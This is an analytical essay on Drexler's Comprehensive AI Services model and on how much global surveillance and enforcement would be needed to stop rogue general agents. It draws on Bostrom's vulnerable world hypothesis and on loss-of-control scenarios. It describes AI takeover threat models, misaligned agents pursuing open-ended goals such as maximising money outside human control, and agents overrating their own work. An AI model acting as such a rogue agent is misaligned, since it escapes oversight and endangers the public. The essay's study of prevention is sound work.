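# Keeping a World of AI Services Free of Rogue General Agents: How Much Global Enforcement It Takes

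## The services plan and the condition it depends on

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence could develop, in which general capability comes from a large and growing stock of separate services, one of which is building new services. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, as an alternative to the view then common in AI safety that progress ends in one enormously capable system with its own goals.

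The model also includes a plan for defence. Drexler thought it likely that somebody would build the dangerous kind of system unless others actively prevented it, and he argued that a world well supplied with AI services could hold such a system in check. But services capable enough to do that are also capable enough to help build such a system, so somebody has to stop people from using them that way or catch those who try. Drexler asked how much policing this would take but left the question open.

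### Services, agents and the models underneath

An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task for a client, either a person or another program, and then stops. Drexler's standard example is translation. A very good translation system might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and human psychology. It could outdo every human translator and still do nothing between jobs. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and said it was not an agent.

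A general agent is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains with little human direction. The talk gives the example of a learning system with free access to the internet that somebody has set to make as much money as it can. That goal is never complete, and almost any skill or resource helps with it, including ones the owner never thought of. A general agent becomes rogue once it acts outside the control of any responsible person or body, whether by accident or because its builder wanted it to.

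Many useful systems fall between the translator and the money-maker. A self-driving car plans and acts, so Drexler counts it as an agent, but it delivers a bounded service. A coding assistant that works on a job for some hours and hands over the result is also an agent that delivers a bounded service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses "AI agents" for any systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, which covers both the coding assistant and the money-maker. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

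The same models can serve as either. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves, and inference is running the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation during inference. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's own computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper,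 Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

One downloaded model can therefore translate letters on one computer and, with different scaffolding and instructions, try to make money on another. In 2019, Drexler expected different kinds of services to run on substantially distinct systems. Because a single model now does the work of many, turning a service into an agent is easier than he supposed.

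### Why capable services should come first

Drexler wanted to replace a picture that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), examined the case where that machine is an agent that improves itself, becomes more capable than everyone else and takes control, while humanity has nothing comparable on its side.

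Drexler starts from how people actually do AI research. It consists of tasks such as designing architectures, writing benchmarks and laying out chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these as well, piece by piece. Progress then speeds up across a whole body of tools without any one system rewriting itself. There is a point about order here too. A self-improving agent would need great skill at building AI before it had the skills to seize power, and developers who possessed that building skill could turn it to ordinary services first. By the time anyone made a superintelligent agent, the world would already have services at the same level. (Drexler also holds that a general agent would add little of value to such a world, which is a separate and more contested claim.)

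This matters because power is relative. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a "superpower" in an area like hacking or strategic planning only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Drexler therefore argues that even an enormously capable agent has no superpower when placed among defenders with comparable tools. He adds that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system, so people can set diverse systems to check one another. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) explains in *Book Review* that some services would notice a rogue agent causing trouble, others would plan how to get rid of it, and military research services would design the weapons to fight it.

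The plan's weak point is Drexler's hedge that high-level services "will (or readily could)" precede high-level agents, because "readily could" describes an option that developers would have to take. Recent practice is not very encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that deployment of AI agents increased sharply in 2025 and that the agents' autonomy rose in parallel. They name OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, and say that governance mechanisms for such systems are only just beginning to emerge. This doesn't refute Drexler, since an agent that does bounded jobs for a client is a service in his sense. But it does show that developers are releasing agents faster than the means of governing them are developing, while the plan needs governance to come first.

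### Four steps, and what they ask of people who never agreed

Drexler sets out the defence in a few pages, in Section 32 of the report. He begins with existing security measures, which include police, local surveillance, military intelligence, arms control and defensive weapons. The chief strategic flaw of these defences is the security dilemma, in which one state's defences can also be used to attack, so its neighbours arm in response. He suggests that AI services could supply security that is impartial and genuinely defensive, and that works "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors". He explicitly sets aside the questions of what people would perceive, prefer and do about it, though these arise at every step.

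The work begins with a design contest in which red teams of AI services devise attacks and blue teams devise defences. The contest runs in simulations that give the attackers an advantage in quality and the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they need. A thorough contest would have to approximate what Bostrom calls technological completion, which means knowing, at least at the level of designs, more or less everything that technology can build. This stage requires the least of outsiders because it happens in simulation. However, someone would still have a catalogue of the best ways to attack the world, and a leak would also harm people who had no part in the contest.

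Then the defenders deploy the winning designs before any attack, with more than adequate physical and computational resources. A state that has not consented must live beside a very powerful security system while there is no rogue agent to justify it, and must believe that the system is purely defensive. This is the security dilemma again. Drexler answers that the services would be defensive by design, but that helps only if a suspicious rival can verify the design.

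Surveillance is the third and most demanding step. It must gather enough information to set reliable upper bounds on the threatening physical capabilities of "potentially untrustworthy actors". An inspector who finds nothing in nine workshops still can't set a limit on what their owner could do if there may be a tenth. Bounding the capabilities of a person or state therefore means accounting for every place those capabilities might be. Since nobody can say in advance who will turn out to be untrustworthy, surveillance has to start with a great many people who have done nothing wrong. Drexler asks that the bounds not be "excessively conservative", which would spare people some needless suspicion, but they would still be watched.

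In the 2018 talk, Drexler listed turning surveillance into something "actually attractive and benign" among the problems that people would have to solve to reach a good outcome. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) later discussed structured transparency, in which technical controls hold overseers to agreed patterns of access under permissions that the parties can revoke. This would make inspection easier to accept, though reliability and trust remain serious difficulties.

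The last step is to forestall threats with amply resourced physical measures, which amount to force or something close to it. Drexler allows that crude measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on the physical resources that people may hold. Well-designed measures could presumably be milder, and their designers would optimise them for acceptability "conditioned on global effectiveness". The measures must therefore be effective, and designers can make them only as acceptable as that requirement allows. A person or state that rejects every effective measure will still be subject to one, possibly before doing anything wrong.

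### Where the argument states its own condition

Drexler acknowledges that this plan depends on constraints. In Section 29 of the report, he writes that any world with comprehensive AI services could, "absent imposed constraints", provide the service of building superintelligent general agents. In Section 33, he makes the broader claim that, "absent systemic constraints", advanced AI will let people build systems that are radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes. Elsewhere he grants that services lower the barriers to general agents and could empower bad actors. He does not say in any of these passages who imposes the constraints, or on whom.

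The condition also applies to the surveillance step, in a different form. If surveillance fails to establish the limits of what even one untrusted actor can do, the defenders do not know how large a defence they need and cannot be sure the design contest has given them the ample margin of safety it was meant to secure.

The third form is the easiest to miss because it appears in a heading, "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities". The argument under that heading is that a civilisation with superintelligent-level services could mobilise enormous resources for its own stability. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect that the preparation would go unopposed. The argument concerns what "civilizations as a whole" can be expected to pursue, and a civilisation divided into rival states does not prepare together.

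Drexler himself uses this objection against a rival plan, in which a single benevolent agent takes charge of the world. He rejects that plan partly because he expects the attempt to provoke pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors. A services-based defence is more promising in one respect, since many states could run it jointly and nobody would have to trust a machine to decide the future. But a government told to open its facilities and accept limits on its equipment would have some of the same reasons to resist.

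Drexler's fullest answer to opposition comes in the talk, where he says stability depends on taking the right measures beforehand and on "aligned goals among many actors". He argues that AI would expand production so much that a good division of the gains could leave nearly everyone far better off, with billionaires keeping their relative position, the government of China content, and poor people in rural Africa much richer. Leaving nobody with much to oppose could work on parties who want wealth and safety, but it offers little to one who wants the general agent itself, for military advantage or out of curiosity. Drexler has since written about pressure as well as reward. In *AI Prospects*, he summarises a May 2025 essay, "Coercive Cooperation", as a case for using strategic pressure to overcome barriers to mutual benefit.

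Drexler's section on defence ends by listing what it leaves unsettled: security policies and physical enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutional orders, the range of legal systems that could exist side by side, and how the interests of "powerful, risk-averse actors" might align well enough to make the transition. He acknowledges that the whole account is an abstract sketch, but these open questions cover most of what a government would want to know before signing an agreement. Enforcement would require rules on who may use force inside another country's borders and on what evidence. Entrenchment is harder, because a security order that holds whatever hostile actors prefer may also hold against citizens who only want to reform it. Somebody would have to design a way of amending it that a would-be builder of rogue agents could not exploit. Allowing different legal systems also creates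 a conflict, since a country that exercised its independence by permitting general agents on its own soil would endanger its neighbours.

A services-based defence works only if, wherever someone could build a rogue agent, others deter them from trying, detect the attempt in time to stop it, or prevent it outright.

Deterrence works when someone who could build a rogue agent decides against it because they expect the penalty to outweigh the gain. They must have something to lose and believe the threat. Deterrence can also make careless people more careful, but it cannot prevent an accident that nobody foresaw.

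Detection works if others notice an attempt to build a rogue agent and respond while the agent can still be contained. This requires both the surveillance and the physical measures in Drexler's plan, because noticing an attempt doesn't stop it. Deterrence also depends on detection, since a builder who expects to stay hidden has no penalty to fear. Failures of detection are hard to recognize because inspectors find nothing both when nobody is building an agent and when they are looking in the wrong place.

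Prevention works by denying builders the chips, model weights and help from AI services that they need to make a rogue general agent. It does not depend on anyone's motives, so it covers reckless and fanatical builders as well as calculating ones. But if even one model capable enough to form the core of a general agent were released with open weights, access to those weights could never again be controlled. Prevention also burdens the most people, because a rule that keeps a dangerous model from everyone also blocks harmless uses such as translation.

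## Testing whether anyone would build a general agent

If nobody wanted to build a general agent, enforcement would be unnecessary. Drexler comes close to saying that nobody has a good reason to want one. Section 12 of his report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent here is a general agent that can also improve itself. His critics answer that somebody will build one anyway.

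### Whether an agent adds anything to services

People who think general agents are inevitable tend to give one of two reasons. Some expect self-improving AI to become such an agent, which Drexler disputes with his account of how AI research speeds up. Others expect agents to be too valuable for developers to resist. Drexler replies that the things people want from AI, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, are all services. New needs require new services, and comprehensive AI services by definition include a way to make them.

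Drexler defines CAIS so broadly that the claim that services can do whatever an agent can is very hard to refute by example. He says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and he counts coordinating other services behind a single interface as a service. On his account, anyone who names a task that only an agent could do has either misunderstood the model or denied that it is feasible. Critics can still dispute whether a collection of bounded services can do a job as cheaply and as well as one agent.

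Drexler thinks AI services can do the work of a general agent. Developers can test a service's components separately, reuse the ones that work and have independent systems check one another's proposals. In 2019 he also expected a general agent to require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services would grow out of ordinary engineering. In his view, a developer who chose to build the agent would take on harder and riskier work without producing anything more.

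Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts that services will probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything, but he doubts that they will stay competitive after that. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. While writing the critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He adds that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it will be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

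Events have supported Ngo on this last point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, criticises Drexler for neglecting foundation models, which now do the work of many services. Drexler has since accepted that these models may make general agents easier to build, though he still knows of no persuasive argument that such agents are more valuable than services. I think this concession matters more than it seems to, because Section 12 weighs the value of an agent against the difficulty of making one. People would have needed a compelling reason to build an agent when doing so took a breakthrough, but a weak reason is enough if they can make a crude one from an existing model, some scaffolding and a standing instruction.

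The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will also be more intelligent. Branwen compares "tool AIs", which compute answers for people to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves. Branwen reasons that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps, because an agent that takes no actions is just a tool. Branwen's examples include systems that choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which parts of an input to attend to. But those choices occur inside a calculation or a training run. A translation system makes such choices when it attends to the important words of a sentence, and it still stops when the sentence ends. The argument is a good one for building adaptive systems, but gives much less support for building systems with open-ended goals.

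### Profit, speed, rivalry, curiosity and malice

Drexler's reply to the objection that someone will build a general agent anyway works much better against some motives for building one than against others.

Profit is the motive that critics mention most. Developers make their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Branwen says that people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice on which stock to buy. Drexler can reply that services could also find opportunities and act on them, and for most businesses this seems right. The reply is weaker for an individual who wants a larger bank balance and doesn't care how it grows. Drexler measures value by the services that AI delivers, but this person could gain by taking money from others without producing anything, and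 would pay to avoid thinking of the next task. Drexler acknowledges that people may well build agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", and that such agents present particularly difficult problems.

Speed is a reason to remove people from a process. Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one slow step limits a whole process. If human approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading algorithm can at most double the speed of the decision. More generally, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time, faster machines can multiply the pace by at most 1/*h*. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial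 as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

However, a trading algorithm that acts without approval is still a narrow system, and Drexler would call it a service. Speed gives a firm a reason to drop the person who approves each step, but not to give the system an open-ended goal. Drexler also argues that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and the arithmetic supports him. If directors spend a day reviewing a plan that takes a year to carry out, *h* is tiny and removing them saves almost no time.

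Ngo describes how a company could still end up with a general agent through steps that each look like buying a better service. Suppose that one AI gives a chief executive strategic advice that the executive cannot improve on, and another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and somebody may well tell it to "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. A company could preserve some control by keeping a person to approve the advice. But a person who cannot improve on the advice is poorly placed to judge it, and would be closer to a board member who can dismiss a manager than to the manager.

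A company that would be content with services may still build a general agent because it fears that a competitor has one, and armed states have the same fear with more at stake. Drexler writes that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents". That is plausible if everyone knows how little an agent adds, but a rival who is unsure may build one as insurance. Ngo gives such a rival reason to worry, because he expects unified agents to overtake systems of services eventually. He thinks they will have a more efficient internal structure and will work harder at improving themselves. He also thinks it unwise to rely on global coordination to prevent this, since people are generally bad at it.

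Drexler himself expects scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations to encourage work on open-ended, self-directed agents, whether or not they are useful. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes the same prediction because machine learning researchers "love making things". Such curiosity is now easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick tried out Anthropic's newest model by asking it to do the most impressive thing it could, and later to start a profitable business. Mollick was testing a company's own supervised system, which is far from a rogue agent, but the instruction to start a profitable business, which he only had to type, is close to Drexler's own example of a dangerous goal.

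It is harder to assess whether anyone would build a general agent out of malice. Most people who want to do harm have bounded aims, such as stealing from a bank or shutting down a hospital's computers, and a service will usually be enough for them, as it is for honest customers. The exceptions, probably very few, are people who want the harm to continue after the police have caught them, or who do not care whether they can stop it. The lack of an off switch attracts these people, so the argument that general agents have little practical value would not deter them.

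### What people have paid for so far

The best public measure of paid work by AI agents is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, most of them past jobs by freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and the median cost was $200. An agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

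In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise came from better test conditions, as the July tests gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for Fable 5.2, a later version.

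Every project in the index ends when the client has the finished work, so a high score shows that AI is getting good at what Drexler calls services, not that people want general agents. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require interaction with people, and work such as search-engine optimisation where the results take time to appear. An agent that keeps going would have the clearest advantage on those jobs, so we can't use the index to judge whether anyone would pay for that advantage.

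The evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute over how to build such systems. A single model now designs rings, animates advertisements and draws floor plans, much as Ngo predicted. But the Center for AI Safety got better results by pairing that model with an independent critic, the kind of arrangement Drexler recommends, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. An automated judge was too optimistic as well, putting the automation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.9% when human evaluators had put it at 6.3%. An agent left alone with an open-ended goal would depend much more on its own judgement than a service, whose client can reject bad work. For the moment, this is a practical reason to prefer services.

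Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the typical buyer wants bounded work. The achievements Anthropic advertised for Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 include software migrations, three working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, all of which are jobs that finish. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* quotes a pitch for "the most ambitious, open-ended technical work", but this seems to mean hard projects that have an end but no clear route to it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for an employee, so an employer who wanted to give an AI a permanent role with broad duties would have reason to wait.

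The way companies charge for these systems also favours bounded work. Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2 by the token, a short piece of text, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this is 20% less than for the previous version. Even at the lower price, an agent that runs continuously keeps adding to its bill, so its owner has to believe that it will keep earning more than it costs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. Even when clients spend more, they often hire people. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more work than others.

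So Drexler deserves a good deal of credit, because most of the agents that companies sell do bounded tasks on the provider's computers, and he counted such agents as services from the start. But there are two reasons for caution. Kan and colleagues designed their benchmark around the fields where they think the strongest models matter most, including quantitative trading and AI that improves AI. Buyers in those two fields can always use more of what the system produces, so the incentives that Branwen and Ngo describe should be strongest there. The rapid growth of the open-source project OpenClaw also shows that many people want agent software they can run themselves, and the large companies' sales figures would not show what those people do with it.

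### Why one builder is enough

Drexler's argument is about the typical builder, who has customers or a budget and will compare an agent with the alternatives. But the objection holds if even one person or group decides to build an agent anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 parties could build a dangerous general agent and that each independently has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them builds it is more than 99% (1 − 0.995^1,000). If better services cut each party's chance to 0.1%, the chance that somebody builds an agent is still about 63%. With only ten able parties, it is about 5% even at the original 0.5% each.

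This calculation assumes that the parties decide independently, but real decisions are not independent. If the parties tend to make the same choice, for instance because they all read the same warnings, the chance that nobody builds is higher than calculated. I think the general point still holds, because the five motives belong to different people. A good supply of services might satisfy almost everyone who wants profit and have no effect on a curious researcher. Drexler himself expects somebody to build a general agent unless others prevent it.

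Enforcement would still look very different depending on whether he is right about the typical builder. If he is, enforcers will mostly face small groups with limited money, and large companies will lose little from a prohibition. If he is wrong, enforcers will have to stop some of the world's richest organisations from building something they badly want.

Fading demand for open-ended agents can only be shown where such agents are legal, affordable and good enough to be worth having. Elsewhere, low use might only mean that they are banned or don't work. Low use in 2025 could have had the second explanation, since the best agent then failed on more than 97% of freelance projects. Where the conditions are met, the useful measure is the share of agent computing time that goes to systems with a standing goal and no date or delivery at which they stop. If that share kept falling while total use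 of agents rose, and if users of open-source agents were also giving them bounded jobs, Drexler's view of the typical builder would look right. A rising share, especially in trading or AI research, would be evidence against it. Neither trend would be much evidence about people who hide what they are doing, so even a clear fall would not show that nobody was willing to build such an agent.

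## Applying the vulnerable world hypothesis to general agents

Somebody will probably build a general agent, but that alone does not determine how hard governments must work to prevent it. The world copes with the dangerous things people already make because few people can make the worst of them or because each one does limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology escaped both limits. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

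His main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, governments could not have got rid of the materials, and any inventive student could have destroyed a city. Sooner or later some people would have done it, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

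### The hypothesis and its threshold

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
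- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are involved.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. A rogue agent could therefore steal billions of dollars or shut down a country's hospitals and still cause far less harm than devastation requires. Bostrom wanted a threshold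 at which the harm could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, so anyone who proposes such measures against general agents has to show that the agents could do that much harm.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. When an interviewer asked him in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) whether the world was already vulnerable, he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from that stage.

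Whether general agents are a black ball also depends on what protections the world has. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), points out that fire is much easier to deal with where people have fire-retardant materials, firefighting equipment and suitable laws. Bostrom likewise describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, with one closing when protection becomes good and cheap enough to prevent unacceptable damage. Drexler's services-based defence is a plan to have that protection in place before general agents create a vulnerability.

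### Four ways to get a rogue agent

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably survive in a world with this technology, so it might not qualify. A technology that let the same team make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release would qualify.

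A malicious builder's agent could be like the pathogen, where one is enough, if it can overpower everyone else. If defenders with comparable services can contain it, it is more like the bomb, and devastation would take many such agents, probably at the same time. A services-based defence can therefore do some good even if some builders still make agents, but it has to withstand the most capable agent that any of them makes.

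Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a draft of Bostrom's paper, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. The post also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the AK-47 and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar on one theoretical index, and that the heavier weapons require big support teams. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trend is obvious, but it is weaker against general agents, because a capable agent could do the support team's work itself. Researchers could address Hanson's complaint about missing data by recording how many people and how much money it takes to cause a given amount of harm, and checking whether those numbers fall as AI improves.

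A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to use that ability, even if they do not want the devastation. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear explosion has a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that they need ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the same class, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. Two states racing to build general agents could be in this position even if both governments would prefer that no such agents existed.

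In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain by doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up, as it would in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom imagines an action that would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He guesses that saving each person less than 1% of their annual income might be enough to tempt that many, which is under $500 a year for somebody who earns $50,000. An agent that made its owner $500 by outbidding strangers or exploiting loopholes would hardly look like a threat, but billions of them might leave people with little control over the economy. Drexler's defence suits this case worst, because it depends on containing an exceptional agent and here there isn't one. The case is also the most speculative, as nobody has shown how such small harms would add up to devastation.

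Lastly, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that leads people to devastate civilisation inadvertently. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A developer who released a general agent believing it was a harmless service would make the same sort of mistake. Bostrom limits the label to cases where the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well. If they went ahead only because they were racing, he counts the accident as Type-2a. Better testing might uncover a hidden fault, but developers in a race also need a reason to wait for the results.

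### Why an accident is enough

Bostrom notes that Type-0 can be seen as the extreme case of Type-1, in which no ill-intentioned people are required. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI could reach that point. The process starts with a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI has, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. People may have given it these under competitive pressure, or it may have acquired them itself. From then on, a trigger is all that is needed for the loss of control to happen.

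The trigger could be misalignment, meaning the AI's goals differ from what people intended. It could also be a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working properly even though its goals are not at fault. Stix and colleagues cite early language models that, when asked about one very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute". They compare the situation to an already assembled bomb that needs only a spark.

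Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment is then "a roll of the dice", and that society will almost certainly face a loss of control in the end. Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes from one deployment to the next. If each deployment carries a constant 1-in-10,000 chance, the chance of at least one loss of control in 10,000 deployments is about 63%. But if each deployment is 1% less risky than the one before, the total chance stays below 1% no matter how many deployments there are. Stix and colleagues deliberately offer no probabilities, so they show that an accident could be enough, but not that one is nearly certain. They also count events that people could still contain at great cost, and many of those would fall short of Bostrom's threshold.

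Of the two triggers, misalignment seems more likely to produce a rogue agent, because a system with the wrong goals can still plan competently, which a system that talks nonsense usually can't do. Either way, the builder has no bad intentions, so they would pass a background check and the police would find no plot.

### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. Stopping technological development altogether is hardly realistic, and he thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Drexler's plan supplies the protective services, but it assumes that someone slows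 the development of general agents.

A ban on general agents alone also assumes that AI services are safe. Nick Bostrom told Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast (republished by The Cognitive Revolution as *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*) that a black ball would most likely come from something that intermediate levels of AI make possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. Such a tool does one job and stops, so it is a service in Drexler's sense, and the ban would leave it legal.

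In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping the space of possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as essentially random, which is a little unfair because Bostrom allows that a ball's texture may hint at its colour. A map would not be enough for general agents, because researchers have written about self-improving machines since the 1960s and some people still want to build them.

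Defenders of open and rapid progress recommend speeding up research instead. If every dangerous technology has an antidote that can be invented, faster research shortens the time that the world must survive without it. This argument is reasonable for vaccines, because they are inventions. But a defence based on AI services also requires governments to agree on surveillance and the use of force, and faster research does not speed up those negotiations.

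The most useful of Bostrom's narrower proposals comes from biology. Instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, a small number of closely monitored providers would keep the machines and make DNA to order. A provider could check who was ordering, refuse to make dangerous sequences and keep records. An AI company that keeps a model on its own computers and sells access to it can control use in the same ways. Drexler's definition of a service does not guarantee this control, because a bounded task can run on anybody's computer, and a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without a provider.

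AI orders are also harder to check than DNA orders. A DNA provider can compare a sequence with a list of known dangers, but "help me make money" could be a request for advice or the first step toward a general agent. A customer can also split a job among several companies. Bostrom finds two weaknesses in existing controls on dangerous pathogens that would also affect AI. Bad actors can seek out countries with laxer rules, and the controls focus on physical materials even though information is increasingly the greater concern.

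Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range covering three orders of magnitude and 5% of a range covering six.

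The prospect of widely shared gains, which Drexler describes, could do more to reduce Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few states matter there and most of them want wealth and safety. Bostrom observes that even a world in which striking first was safe would be much less alarming if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

### Policing everyone

AI services can help most with preventive policing. Bostrom illustrates it with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and nearby objects. If anything looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" examines the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and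 people watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. This is true if average output per person is above $14,000. If the world had 7.7 billion people and a GDP of $88 trillion at market exchange rates in 2019, the bill would have been $1.08 trillion, or 1.2% of GDP, slightly more than he claims. If GDP adjusted for price differences between countries was $135 trillion, the share would have been 0.8%. The claim is about right, but he gives no breakdown of the $140. That is 1.6 cents per hour of surveillance, which would have to cover the tag, the data, the AI and the officers.

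The Panopticon is better suited to policing bombs and germs than software. Bostrom points out that the cameras would record what people typed and what was on their screens, so the authorities would not need to break encryption. That would help them catch anyone setting up a general agent. But an agent that is already running does not need a keyboard, so the authorities would have to monitor computers as well as people to find it.

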